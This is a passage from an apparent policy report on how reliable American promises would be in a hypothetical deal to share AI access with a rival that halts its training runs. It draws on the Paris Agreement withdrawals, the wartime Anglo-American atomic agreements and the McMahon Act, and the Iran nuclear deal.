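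No court ruled on the clash before the United States had left. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* dates the release of the full opinion to December 2020, after the exit was final. Executive agencies generally treat such opinions as binding until the office withdraws them, so a later president who wanted to ignore a similar limit on leaving an AI deal would already have legal advice in favor of doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes a stricter law that Congress has since passed against leaving NATO.

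### The argument for a vote on the way out

Koh goes further than the Restatement. He argues that a president acting alone has no general power to leave international agreements, and that neither *Goldwater* nor *Kucinich* established one, because neither court decided the merits. He proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement requires a similar degree of approval to joining it. To leave a Senate treaty, a president would need the approval of Congress or of two thirds of the Senate.

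Under Koh's rule, an AI deal with Senate consent could survive a hostile successor who lacked the votes to leave it, but a political commitment would gain no protection, since no legislator had approved it. However, no court has adopted the rule. Nevitt and Patel call it compelling but untested, and Biniaz describes the president's power to withdraw alone as the mainstream legal view. Another objection is practical, since a country that needed two thirds of its senators to leave a bad treaty might join fewer good ones.

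A more moderate argument starts from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel mills case. Jackson wrote that a president's power rises and falls with Congress's support. It is greatest when Congress has authorised him and at its "lowest ebb" when he defies a statute. In the "zone of twilight" between, Congress has said nothing, and its silence may encourage him to act. Nevitt and Patel place most treaty withdrawals there. On this reasoning, a clear ban on leaving would put the president in his weakest position, but someone would still have to persuade a court to hear the case. Bradley guesses, as Schonhardt reports, that judges would either decline to hear a challenge to a climate exit or rule for the president.

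Hathaway's case for agreements that both houses approve depends partly on Congress's ability to attach stricter rules on withdrawal. The 2018 opinion leaves room for her view, because the office mentioned that Congress had set no limits on withdrawal from NAFTA. The 2020 opinion leaves much less room. If Congress cannot make a president wait 120 days before giving notice under a treaty, his lawyers would probably say the same about an agreement approved by ordinary majorities. The rival would then have to judge both what the approving law required and whether the next president would obey it.

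### An agreement designed to avoid the Senate

Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement faced a choice that negotiators of an AI bargain would also face. They could write strong obligations and risk defeat in the Senate, or weaker ones that a president could accept alone. American negotiators had already seen strong obligations fail at home with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which richer countries accepted emissions targets while China and India did not. Bill Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sought the Senate's approval, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

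Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and updates it every five years. Countries must prepare and submit these plans, but international law does not oblige them to meet their targets. On the last day of negotiations, American negotiators got "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets. Gerrard explains in Carbon Brief that the Obama administration considered Senate approval unnecessary because the agreement put no binding obligations on the United States. This is a simplification, because the duty to submit a plan is binding. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) gives another justification: Barack Obama and Joe Biden both relied on the 1992 UN climate convention to join without the Senate. On that view, Paris only filled in the details of a treaty that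 senators had already accepted.

Obama promised to cut US emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. The target was not legally binding, which made it easy for the United States to join the agreement. It also meant that a successor could drop the target immediately without breaking or leaving the agreement.

### Four years of membership, four changes of status

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a country cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for that country, and the notice takes effect a year after the UN receives it. Together these periods last four years, the length of a presidential term.

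| Step | President | Formal act | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Leaves | Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoins | Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Leaves again | Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The Paris Agreement took effect for the United States four days before Trump's first election. He announced in June 2017 that he would leave, and the UN received a statement of that intention in August, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. He then had to wait more than two years to give formal notice. The United Nations (2019) confirmed the notice on the first day that Article 28 allowed it, and the exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election. Biden signed the papers to return on his first day in office, so the country was outside the agreement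 for 107 days.

Trump's second exit took a quarter as long as his first, because the three-year wait had expired under Biden. He announced it on 20 January 2025 and sent the notice a week later, and the United States was out a year after that. It is the only country to have left the agreement, and it has now done so twice (Schonhardt, 2026, *So long, Paris*). All three changes of president since 2016 have reversed the country's position. Paris is only one agreement, on an issue that sharply divides the two parties, so it is poor evidence of how likely American promises in general are to be reversed. It may be a fair guide for an AI deal that one party campaigns against.

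How much a clause like Article 28 would add to an AI deal depends largely on when the deal starts. In the earlier invented figures, access is worth 10 a year and each change of president brings a 0.5 chance of cancellation. If the twelve-year deal starts on the first day of a term, the three-year wait ends before any successor arrives, so only the year of notice helps, raising the offer's value from 70 to 77.5. If an outgoing president instead signs in his last weeks, changes of president threaten the deal at the start and after years four and eight. The offer is then worth 35 without the clause. With the clause, it is worth about 59, because the first four years are safe and each later cancellation takes a year to take effect.

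Both gains depend on the successor providing the benefits until the exit is complete, and Trump's conduct gives little reason to expect that. In June 2017 he announced that the United States was ceasing "all implementation" of the Paris Agreement, though the country formally remained a member for another 41 months. A president could likewise leave the rival's account open but let the service become useless.

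### Leaving the convention that the Senate approved

The climate convention was, in theory, harder for the president to leave, because it is an Article II treaty that the Senate approved in 1992 without recorded opposition. Trump's first administration stayed in the convention and took a constructive part in its meetings. On 7 January 2026 Trump directed the United States to leave it, along with 65 other international bodies.

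For seven weeks it was unclear whether he meant to withdraw formally. The memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law", but Biniaz and Galbraith noted in Just Security that this was not exactly formal withdrawal. On 27 February 2026 the United States became the first country to give formal notice that it was leaving the convention. According to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026), the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, after the one-year period in Article 25.

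Reuters' *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions* (2026) quotes legal experts who say that Congress would have to approve the exit. Biniaz thinks that Congress could in theory pass a law forbidding the exit but is politically unlikely to, and that such a law would face a constitutional challenge. Meanwhile the administration had largely stopped taking part. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the meetings, stopped its budget contributions and did not file the emissions report that the convention requires. The missing report breached a binding treaty, and Carbon Brief mentions no penalty for it.

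Other governments could learn from the 1992 vote what senators thought at the time, but by 2026 it no longer reflected the country's position. The rival could likewise learn very little from a Senate vote on the AI bargain about the president in year twelve.

### Getting back in

A future president can easily rejoin under international law. He deposits a document with the UN, and the United States becomes a member of the convention 90 days later. It can then rejoin Paris, which admits only members of the convention, after another 30 days. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a president who took office in January 2029 could bring the country back into both within 120 days.

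Lawyers disagree over whether he would need the Senate again. Galbraith and Biniaz argue that the 1992 resolution of consent remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it, and that it does not limit the United States to a single period of membership. Hathaway told Carbon Brief that there is a "very strong case" for this view, citing the International Labour Organization, which the Ford administration left and the Carter administration rejoined without asking Congress. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, is a more erratic precedent. The United States left it under Ronald Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden and announced another departure in 2025.

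Gerrard cautions that no court has tested the theory for the convention. Scientific American reports that some legal experts think the Senate's consent does not last indefinitely. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, believes that a new vote is necessary and that there is now "no way back" for the United States. But courts' reluctance to intervene, which has protected presidents who leave agreements, may also protect a president who rejoins one. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, Gerrard said that if courts call leaving a political question, they might say the same of rejoining.

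Senate approval may therefore make a promise harder to restore. It does little to stop a president from leaving, but it gives opponents a legal argument against the next president who wants to return. Biden could rejoin Paris with a signature because the Senate had never voted on it. By also leaving the convention, which the Senate had approved, Trump made a second return slower and open to legal challenge.

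Even if the United States could easily rejoin the AI bargain, its return would help its rival less than its return to Paris helped the other parties. The atmosphere changed little in the 107 days that the United States spent outside Paris, but a rival that had halted its AI programme could not recover the years it lost.

### Three billion, one billion and nothing

Climate finance is the part of this history that most resembles an offer to share AI. Poorer countries accepted plans to limit emissions, and richer ones agreed to help pay for them. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide money but does not say how much each one owes. Countries therefore set the amounts in separate pledges, which are political commitments, and Congress must appropriate the money for American pledges. The main channel for this money is the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing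 countries.

Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and paid $1 billion, half of it three days before he left office. Trump paid nothing in his first term. Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged a further $3 billion that December, but had paid none of the new pledge when Trump returned to office. Carbon Brief reports that Trump's second administration then cancelled $4 billion of pledged funds. Vasilopoulos, in *United States Moves to Withdraw from UN Climate Treaty*, puts total American payments over the past decade at about $2 billion, which is about a third of the $6 billion that Obama and Biden pledged.

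No successor reclaimed the $2 billion already paid. Recipients lost only the unpaid balance, and those who had planned around it had no legal claim to it. In January 2026 the Treasury announced that the United States would leave the fund and give up its board seat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the fund radical and said its goals conflicted with the need for affordable energy. By leaving, the United States lost its say over how the fund spends money that Americans had already paid in, and the administration evidently did not value that influence enough to stay.

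Other donors can replace some of the American money. The United States contributed around 22 per cent of the core budget of the convention's secretariat, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have committed to covering the gap. But a rival that lost access to the best American models could replace them only if someone else had built equally good models and was willing to share them.

### How the other countries responded

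No other country left Paris after either American exit. China and France answered the 2019 notice with a joint declaration that called the agreement irreversible. VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN* lists the only other countries outside it in January 2026 as Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never ratified it. When Trump decided to leave the convention as well, the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the decision "regrettable and unfortunate". Simon Stiell, who heads the UN's climate secretariat, said in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the decision could only harm American jobs and living standards. In June, at a meeting China co-hosted with the EU and Canada, China's environment minister said that the absence of some countries would not stop or slow the multilateral process, according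 to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site.

Other countries may have lost something when the United States left, even though they stayed in. Staying in demands little when each country sets its own target, and a government that has lost faith can promise less. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, doubts that the talks will make less progress without Washington, but he warns that a long absence could give reluctant governments an excuse not to act. The United States can also obstruct from outside. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025 the administration threatened countries with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions, which governments then delayed.

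Some observers had long doubted American promises. Jennifer Allan, who studies environmental politics at Cardiff University, told Carbon Brief that the United States "has always been an unreliable partner". *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, acknowledged at the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye that trust had suffered and promised to restore it. She expected a full return to leadership only under a Democratic president in 2029.

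Depledge thinks an American exit ten years earlier would have seriously threatened the climate regime, which now has enough momentum to continue. Nearly two hundred other members remain, and they can carry on because they have their own reasons to build cleaner energy. The AI bargain has only two parties, and the rival halts its training runs only in return for access to American AI, so an American exit would end the agreement.

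## How Congress cancelled the wartime promise to share atomic secrets

The closest historical match to the AI bargain is an agreement about the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, Britain gave up atomic projects at home and relied on an American promise to share the results. Three years after the promise, Congress made much of that sharing a crime.

Britain's atomic project at first had more urgency than the American one, according to Andrew Brown's chapter published by Harvard's Belfer Center. The British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. A year later the American work had grown into the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the bomb, and Britain needed access to it. Truman summarises a later message from Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in 1945, in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a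 newspaper extract from Truman's memoirs. According to that summary, Britain had helped "in the confident belief" that it could freely use what the Americans learned, and had concentrated on radar and jet propulsion instead.

### What Roosevelt promised

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed their agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), uses the British code name "Tube Alloys" for the project and sets up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to supervise the work.

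| Subject | What the leaders agreed | Who could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb | Neither country would use it on a third party without the other's consent | Either government |
| Telling others | Neither would pass on information except by mutual consent | Either government |
| Scientific research | "Full and effective interchange" between people working in the same field | Nobody named |
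| Building and running large plants | Case-by-case arrangements, where they would help finish the project sooner | The Combined Policy Committee |
| Post-war industry | Britain would receive whatever terms the American president specified | The president |

The agreement included little about what would happen after the war. Its stated aim was to finish the project as early as possible, and it tied the sharing of plant designs to that aim. Churchill also disclaimed any interest in industrial benefits beyond what the president considered "fair and just", so Britain's commercial share depended on whoever was president when that judgment was made.

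In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a second document at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It was an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation, and it said that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was a strong protection on paper, because neither country could end the arrangement alone. But the aide-mémoire did not define full collaboration or make anyone responsible for carrying it out.

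The Quebec text was a sole executive agreement. *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), an entry in the UK Parliament's treaty records, shows that it took effect on the day it was signed and that Britain did not publish it until 1954. Neither the Quebec text nor the Hyde Park promise went to Congress. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the officials who would have to carry out that promise had no authenticated copy of it, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War*, enclosed a photograph of the text that a trusted officer had brought out by air.

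### Sharing stops before the law changes

The Americans observed the consent clause during the war. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the British representative formally agreed on 4 July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan. By the end of that month, neither signatory was still in office after British voters replaced Churchill with Attlee.

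When the war ended, the Americans told the British that they would share no more information until the governments made new arrangements. Attlee went to Washington to seek them. On 16 November 1945 he, President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history by the State Department's special assistant for atomic affairs, Arneson, describes the negotiations that followed step by step.

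Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, one of the materials for a bomb. American officials doubted that they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also had a legal problem, because the United Nations Charter requires members to register their international agreements. A new atomic pact would have become public just as Washington was asking the world to accept international control. The British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead, but the Americans replied that they would have to report that too. On 15 April 1946 the committee deadlocked.

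Attlee appealed to Truman, who answered that "full and effective" covered basic science and did not oblige the United States to hand over plant designs. Truman wrote that he would not have signed if anyone had told him otherwise. Attlee also urged King to take a strong position on the wording. King declined, according to a note to Truman from Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state (State Department, 1946). Acheson believed that a letter to him from the Canadian embassy was meant to avoid interpreting the wording. Attlee sent a long rebuttal on 7 June. Truman recalls that he could not answer it at once because he could not state a policy to Britain until Congress had acted on a bill to control atomic energy.

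So the executive branch had stopped most of the sharing months before a law banned it. Until August 1946, Truman or a successor could still have reversed that decision.

### What the McMahon Act closed off

On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of American atomic plants, materials and information. Several of its provisions prevented the United States from keeping its promise to Britain (full text in Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946).

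Section 10 barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", covering the manufacture of weapons, the production of bomb materials and the use of those materials to generate power. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to ten years in prison, or twenty if they intended that result. The section made no exception for allies. Other sections banned the export of bomb materials and forbade licences to foreign governments.

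Section 8 of the Act let an international arrangement override any conflicting part of the law, but only if the arrangement was made later and either the Senate had approved it as a treaty or Congress had approved it as an agreement. The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire met neither condition. In a February letter to McMahon, Truman (1946) had asked that the Commission be able to carry out "any international agreements" on inspection, information and similar matters, but Congress granted that power only for agreements that legislators had approved.

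Most of those who wrote the law did not know that it cancelled a promise. The Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement, and in 1952 McMahon told Churchill that if it had, "there would have been no McMahon Act", according to the Wikipedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Part of the agreement had leaked before the law passed, though. A November 1945 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes a British MP, Raymond Blackburn, telling the House of Commons that a secret Quebec agreement had given the United States a virtual monopoly on industrial uses of atomic energy. A reader of that story would have thought that Britain had lost out, and would have had no reason to suspect that the United States owed Britain anything.

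### What Congress did when it found out

Truman's advisers were slow to tell Congress even after the Act had passed. Lilienthal's *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* describes a White House meeting on 16 April 1947 at which someone mentioned that the British were bitter about the loss of information. Truman said he had made no such agreement. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, knew of none either, although a note on the British copy of the Hyde Park paper records that Leahy had received a copy in 1944 to pass to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Lilienthal told them that the Quebec Agreement existed and also covered the use of the bomb, and the others dropped the subject.

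Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned of the agreement on 12 May 1947, according to the Wikipedia article *Quebec Agreement*. The leading Republicans on the subject wanted to remove what was left of the deal, although McMahon's remark suggests that legislators might then have wanted to repair the damage. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting that November at which he and Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, discussed the agreement with Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. The senators were concerned about the clause requiring British consent before the United States could use its own bomb, and Lovett promised to try to scrap it. Vandenberg was satisfied with the plan, but said that if it failed he would propose conditions on long-term aid to England.

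The McMahon Act had cut off information to Britain but left joint uranium purchasing in place, and since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally. Britain's share was piling up unused while the American bomb programme ran short of uranium. Attlee had complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but far less on matters that would benefit Britain.

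### What the modus vivendi traded

In January 1948 the three governments settled on a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement in the form of a committee minute. Britain gave up the right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. Its negotiators had arrived with instructions not to ship any of a uranium stockpile of about 3,200 tons, but they agreed to run it down to a small fraction of its size. They also let the United States take all the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for two years.

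In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Britain was also freed from the clause that had let the American president decide its industrial benefits. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told the Joint Committee that the information terms were "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States stood to learn more than it gave.

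The wartime promise ended in a formally correct way, but only after the McMahon Act had made it nearly worthless. Hyde Park had said that collaboration would last until both sides agreed to stop, and Lovett could report that the wartime agreements, apart from uranium buying, had ended "by mutual consent". But Britain consented under pressure from the United States, which had already stopped keeping the promise. A rival offered a promise that only joint agreement can end should therefore ask what Washington must keep doing while the rival withholds its agreement.

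Lovett's lawyers advised that an informal, interim arrangement needed no Senate vote. This time the administration had cleared its negotiating position with the Joint Committee beforehand, but it did not tell the public. Six years later the government had still not published the text, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament. The exchange also depended on how lawyers interpreted the Act. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science adviser on the bomb, thought that the Act's passage encouraging "free interchange of ideas" might cover what the British wanted. The Commission's lawyer warned that Congress had meant the passage mainly for declassifying papers, and not to authorize secret exchanges with allies.

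### Disclosure by stages

While it was ending cooperation with Britain, Washington was offering a much larger bargain to the whole world, including the Soviet Union. The first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June. Under his plan, other countries would accept international control, and the United States would release its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs last.

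Under the plans for international control, Americans would have a say at each stage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) described its starting point as "a political commitment already made by the United States" to seek international control, and the accompanying letter left the American government to decide later when to end bomb production. Attlee told Parliament that the report did not express the American government's views (Hansard, 1946). Baruch's speech set out an order of steps without dates and made the American contribution subject to the country's constitutional processes and to a working system of control.

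Congress had pushed for this caution. According to Time's *International Safety in a Package*, senators had objected that releasing information by stages would give away too much before real safeguards existed, and Vandenberg went to the White House to extract a promise from Truman. The McMahon Act, which became law seven weeks after Baruch spoke, banned industrial exchanges until both houses voted that the safeguards worked. A treaty with fixed stages could have overridden the Act, but only if two thirds of the Senate accepted it. Without fixed stages, the Soviet Union could have opened its mines and laboratories to inspectors and still had to wait for an American decision.

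Andrei Gromyko answered Baruch within a week by proposing to reverse the order, so that states would ban the bomb first and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Soviet delegates complained that the American plan preserved an American monopoly while others submitted to control. Their objection shares much with the worry that the United States might not keep its promise, but it concerned who would move first and did not depend on whether a later Congress or president might refuse to complete the sequence. The two sides also disagreed about inspection and the Security Council veto. A government chronology in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents shows that the UN commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and adjourned indefinitely in May 1948.

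### How close is the match?

Britain was an ally that had contributed ideas and scientists to the bomb, and an AI rival would have no such claim on American goodwill. American officials hesitated to help Britain build reactors partly because an enemy might attack the reactors. With a promise to share AI with a rival, the recipient is itself the country they worry about. In this respect, the atomic case probably understates the risk that the United States would break its promise to a rival.

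An open AI agreement could not surprise Congress as the Quebec Agreement did, and legislators who had debated it might hesitate to pass a law that broke it. But the events of 1947 suggest that secrecy was only part of the problem, because senators who knew of the promise also disliked its content, above all the British veto. In the terms of this report's first section, the veto shared power, while the exchange of scientific information mainly shared benefits and partly survived.

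The promise was also vague. The 1945 memorandum did not define what cooperation included, so Truman could refuse to share the plant designs and still maintain that he was keeping his word. The twelve-year AI offer could name the models, the speed of service and the hours of computing, which would leave a successor less room for that argument. But precise terms would not guarantee that the offer lasts. Britain lost the collaboration even though the Hyde Park agreement was precise about who could end it.

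The change in American needs explains more than any of these differences. Britain's claim was strongest while the United States wanted its help to finish the bomb, and weakened once Japan surrendered. Only uranium buying, which still served American interests, never stopped. Patell and Guest describe this shift in power, which left uranium as Britain's one good source of bargaining power, most of which it used in 1948. Arneson wrote afterwards that the United States was getting most of the ore available for allocation, and remained more restrictive with information than Britain would have liked.

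Congress eased the restrictions slowly. An October 1951 amendment allowed limited exchanges, but only if they would substantially promote American security and the Joint Committee had thirty days' notice. Britain tested its own atomic bomb a year later. Congress did not open the way to sharing weapon designs until 1958. By then Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and needed the help much less.

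## The Iran nuclear deal and the search for a guarantee

Britain, an ally, gave up atomic work at home for an American promise. Iran made a similar trade in 2015 as an adversary, so its nuclear deal is a better guide to how a rival would treat the AI bargain. Iran dismantled much of its nuclear programme at the start, and the United States was to provide economic benefits for as long as the deal lasted. A new president stopped the benefits in the third year. Iranian negotiators later spent more than a year asking Washington for a guarantee that future presidents would not do the same.

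### What each side gave

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It mainly concerned enrichment, the use of fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of the uranium isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher levels, a bomb. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

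Under the nuclear deal, Iran acted first. According to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*, it shipped out 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of its only reactor capable of producing weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, verified these steps in January 2016. The United States and the EU suspended their nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with Iran, only after this verification. Washington kept most of its primary sanctions, which stop Americans from dealing with Iran.

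| Step | Who took it | How the giver could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving about two thirds of the centrifuges into monitored storage in Iran | Iran | Reinstall them, over months |
| Shipping out 98 per cent of the enriched uranium | Iran | Enrich a new stock, over months or years |
| Pouring concrete into the reactor core | Iran | Build a new core |
| Restoring access to Iranian money held abroad | United States and others | Block whatever Iran had not yet withdrawn |
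| Suspending secondary sanctions | United States | Stop renewing the waivers |

Congress had written many of the sanctions on Iran into law, so President Barack Obama could only suspend them, with waivers that expired every 120 or 180 days depending on the statute. His successors would have to keep renewing the waivers, and if one did nothing, the sanctions would return. An offer to share AI that depended on yearly export licences would have the same weakness, since a hostile president could end it by letting a licence expire.

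### An agreement that nobody signed

On 9 March 2015, while the talks were still under way, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter. The senators wrote that they would regard a deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the senators would remain in office, perhaps for decades. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that such a revocation would violate international law.

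Zarif's answer would have applied to a binding agreement, but the negotiators did not make one. In November 2015 the State Department told Representative Mike Pompeo, who was secretary of state when the sanctions later returned, that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and that nobody had signed it. The department described the deal's contents as political commitments and expected it to succeed because of the inspections and because Iran understood that Washington could restore sanctions. The threat of sanctions gave Iran a reason to keep its word, but the deal provided no penalty for an American exit.

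The administration did not seek Senate approval because it expected to lose the vote. When a congressman asked in July 2015 why the deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Keeping the deal out of treaty form also left the United States free to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated.

Congress still insisted on reviewing the deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 and Obama signed in May 2015, requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not. The president may not relax statutory sanctions during the review, which normally lasts thirty days. Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it. Thirty-four senators could therefore save the deal by upholding a veto, although the same number could have defeated a treaty.

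In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution disapproving the Iran deal and 42 voted against. That was two votes short of the 60 needed, so the resolution stalled and Obama never had to veto it. The House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal therefore went ahead with majorities in both houses against it, and anyone who mistook its survival in Congress for support would have badly underestimated the risk of reversal.

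### A UN resolution with a penalty for one side

The UN Security Council also backed the deal, which could have made the American promise harder to abandon. On 20 July 2015 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and ended earlier UN sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps. But in the resolution the Council only "calls upon" states to support the deal, wording that American lawyers treat as a recommendation. Iran maintained that the American exit violated the resolution, but the United States could veto any Council action on that complaint.

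The resolution's enforcement procedure, known as snapback, worked only against Iran. If a party to the deal complained of significant Iranian non-performance, the old sanctions returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep the sanctions relief in place. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and neither Russia nor China could prevent it. Iran's only remedy against an American breach was to stop keeping its own commitments.

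Washington did lose the use of the snapback procedure by leaving the deal. When the Trump administration tried to trigger it in August 2020, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because the United States was no longer a party. Britain, France and Germany, which were still parties, used it five years later.

An AI bargain endorsed by the Security Council would have a similar defect. The United States could veto any penalties against itself, but a rival without a permanent seat could not. If the rival were China, both sides would have a veto, so the endorsement would make leaving the bargain somewhat more embarrassing but would not help enforce it.

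### The exit of May 2018

On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore the sanctions it had suspended. He objected that the limits on enrichment would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its armed allies in the region. Just Security notes that inspectors had verified Iran's compliance up to that point. Foreign companies had 90 or 180 days to wind up their business with Iran.

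The other governments all stayed in the deal, but many of their companies left Iran. Secondary sanctions made foreign companies choose between Iran's market and America's, and most large firms readily chose America's. The French oil company Total had signed a twenty-year contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's largest gas field. It explained its departure by noting that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that Americans held more than 30 per cent of its shares. Its Chinese state-owned partner in the project had also withdrawn by late 2019. Airbus needed an American export licence because its planes contained American parts, and it lost that licence after delivering three of the 100 aircraft that Iran's national airline had ordered.

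EU trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Tanker-tracking estimates put Iran's oil exports at roughly 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 and below half a million by the summer of 2019. India, which had been one of the main customers, got about 10.5 per cent of its crude imports from Iran in 2018, according to an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver, resumes strikes*. It stopped buying in 2019 when Washington ended a temporary exemption. Iran's oil exports later recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all sold to China at a discount, so the pressure weakened with time.

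European governments tried to protect trade with Iran. The EU forbade its companies to obey the reimposed American sanctions, but it could not force them to do business in Iran. France, Germany and Britain created a company called INSTEX to match payments for imports and exports so that no money had to cross Iran's border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to stop obstructing trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the same day that the United States would end the treaty.

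Iran stayed within the deal's limits for a year after the United States left, then began to exceed them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Its engineers still had their skills, and many centrifuges were in storage inside the country. A rival that had halted its AI training would have more trouble catching up, because AI would have advanced during the halt, whereas the physics of enrichment did not change while Iran held back.

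### Asking for a guarantee in Vienna

Joe Biden wanted to return to the deal but, unlike with the Paris Agreement, did not do so on taking office. Just Security regards this as a missed opportunity. Indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021, and Iran asked for a legally binding assurance that no later president would leave again. American negotiators replied that no president could give one, because the deal was a political commitment and could not bind a successor. In October 2021 Biden joined the leaders of Britain, France and Germany in declaring that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did, a promise for his own term.

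In February 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, least of all an American's, because the United States had left the deal. He suggested that parliaments, including the US Congress, or their speakers at least issue a political statement of commitment. That month Senator Ted Cruz and 32 other Republican senators wrote to Biden that a deal the Senate had not approved as a treaty would probably be torn up, perhaps as early as January 2025. Negotiators therefore discussed ways to make another US withdrawal less damaging to Iran.

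| Substitute | What Iran would have gained | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced centrifuges in sealed storage in Iran | A quicker return to enrichment after another exit | Less warning for Washington if Iran broke the deal |
| Protection for existing contracts | Time for foreign firms to go on working after an exit | Whether a new president would honour the protection |
| Verified sanctions relief first | Oil income before the main nuclear steps | What would happen to the income in later years |

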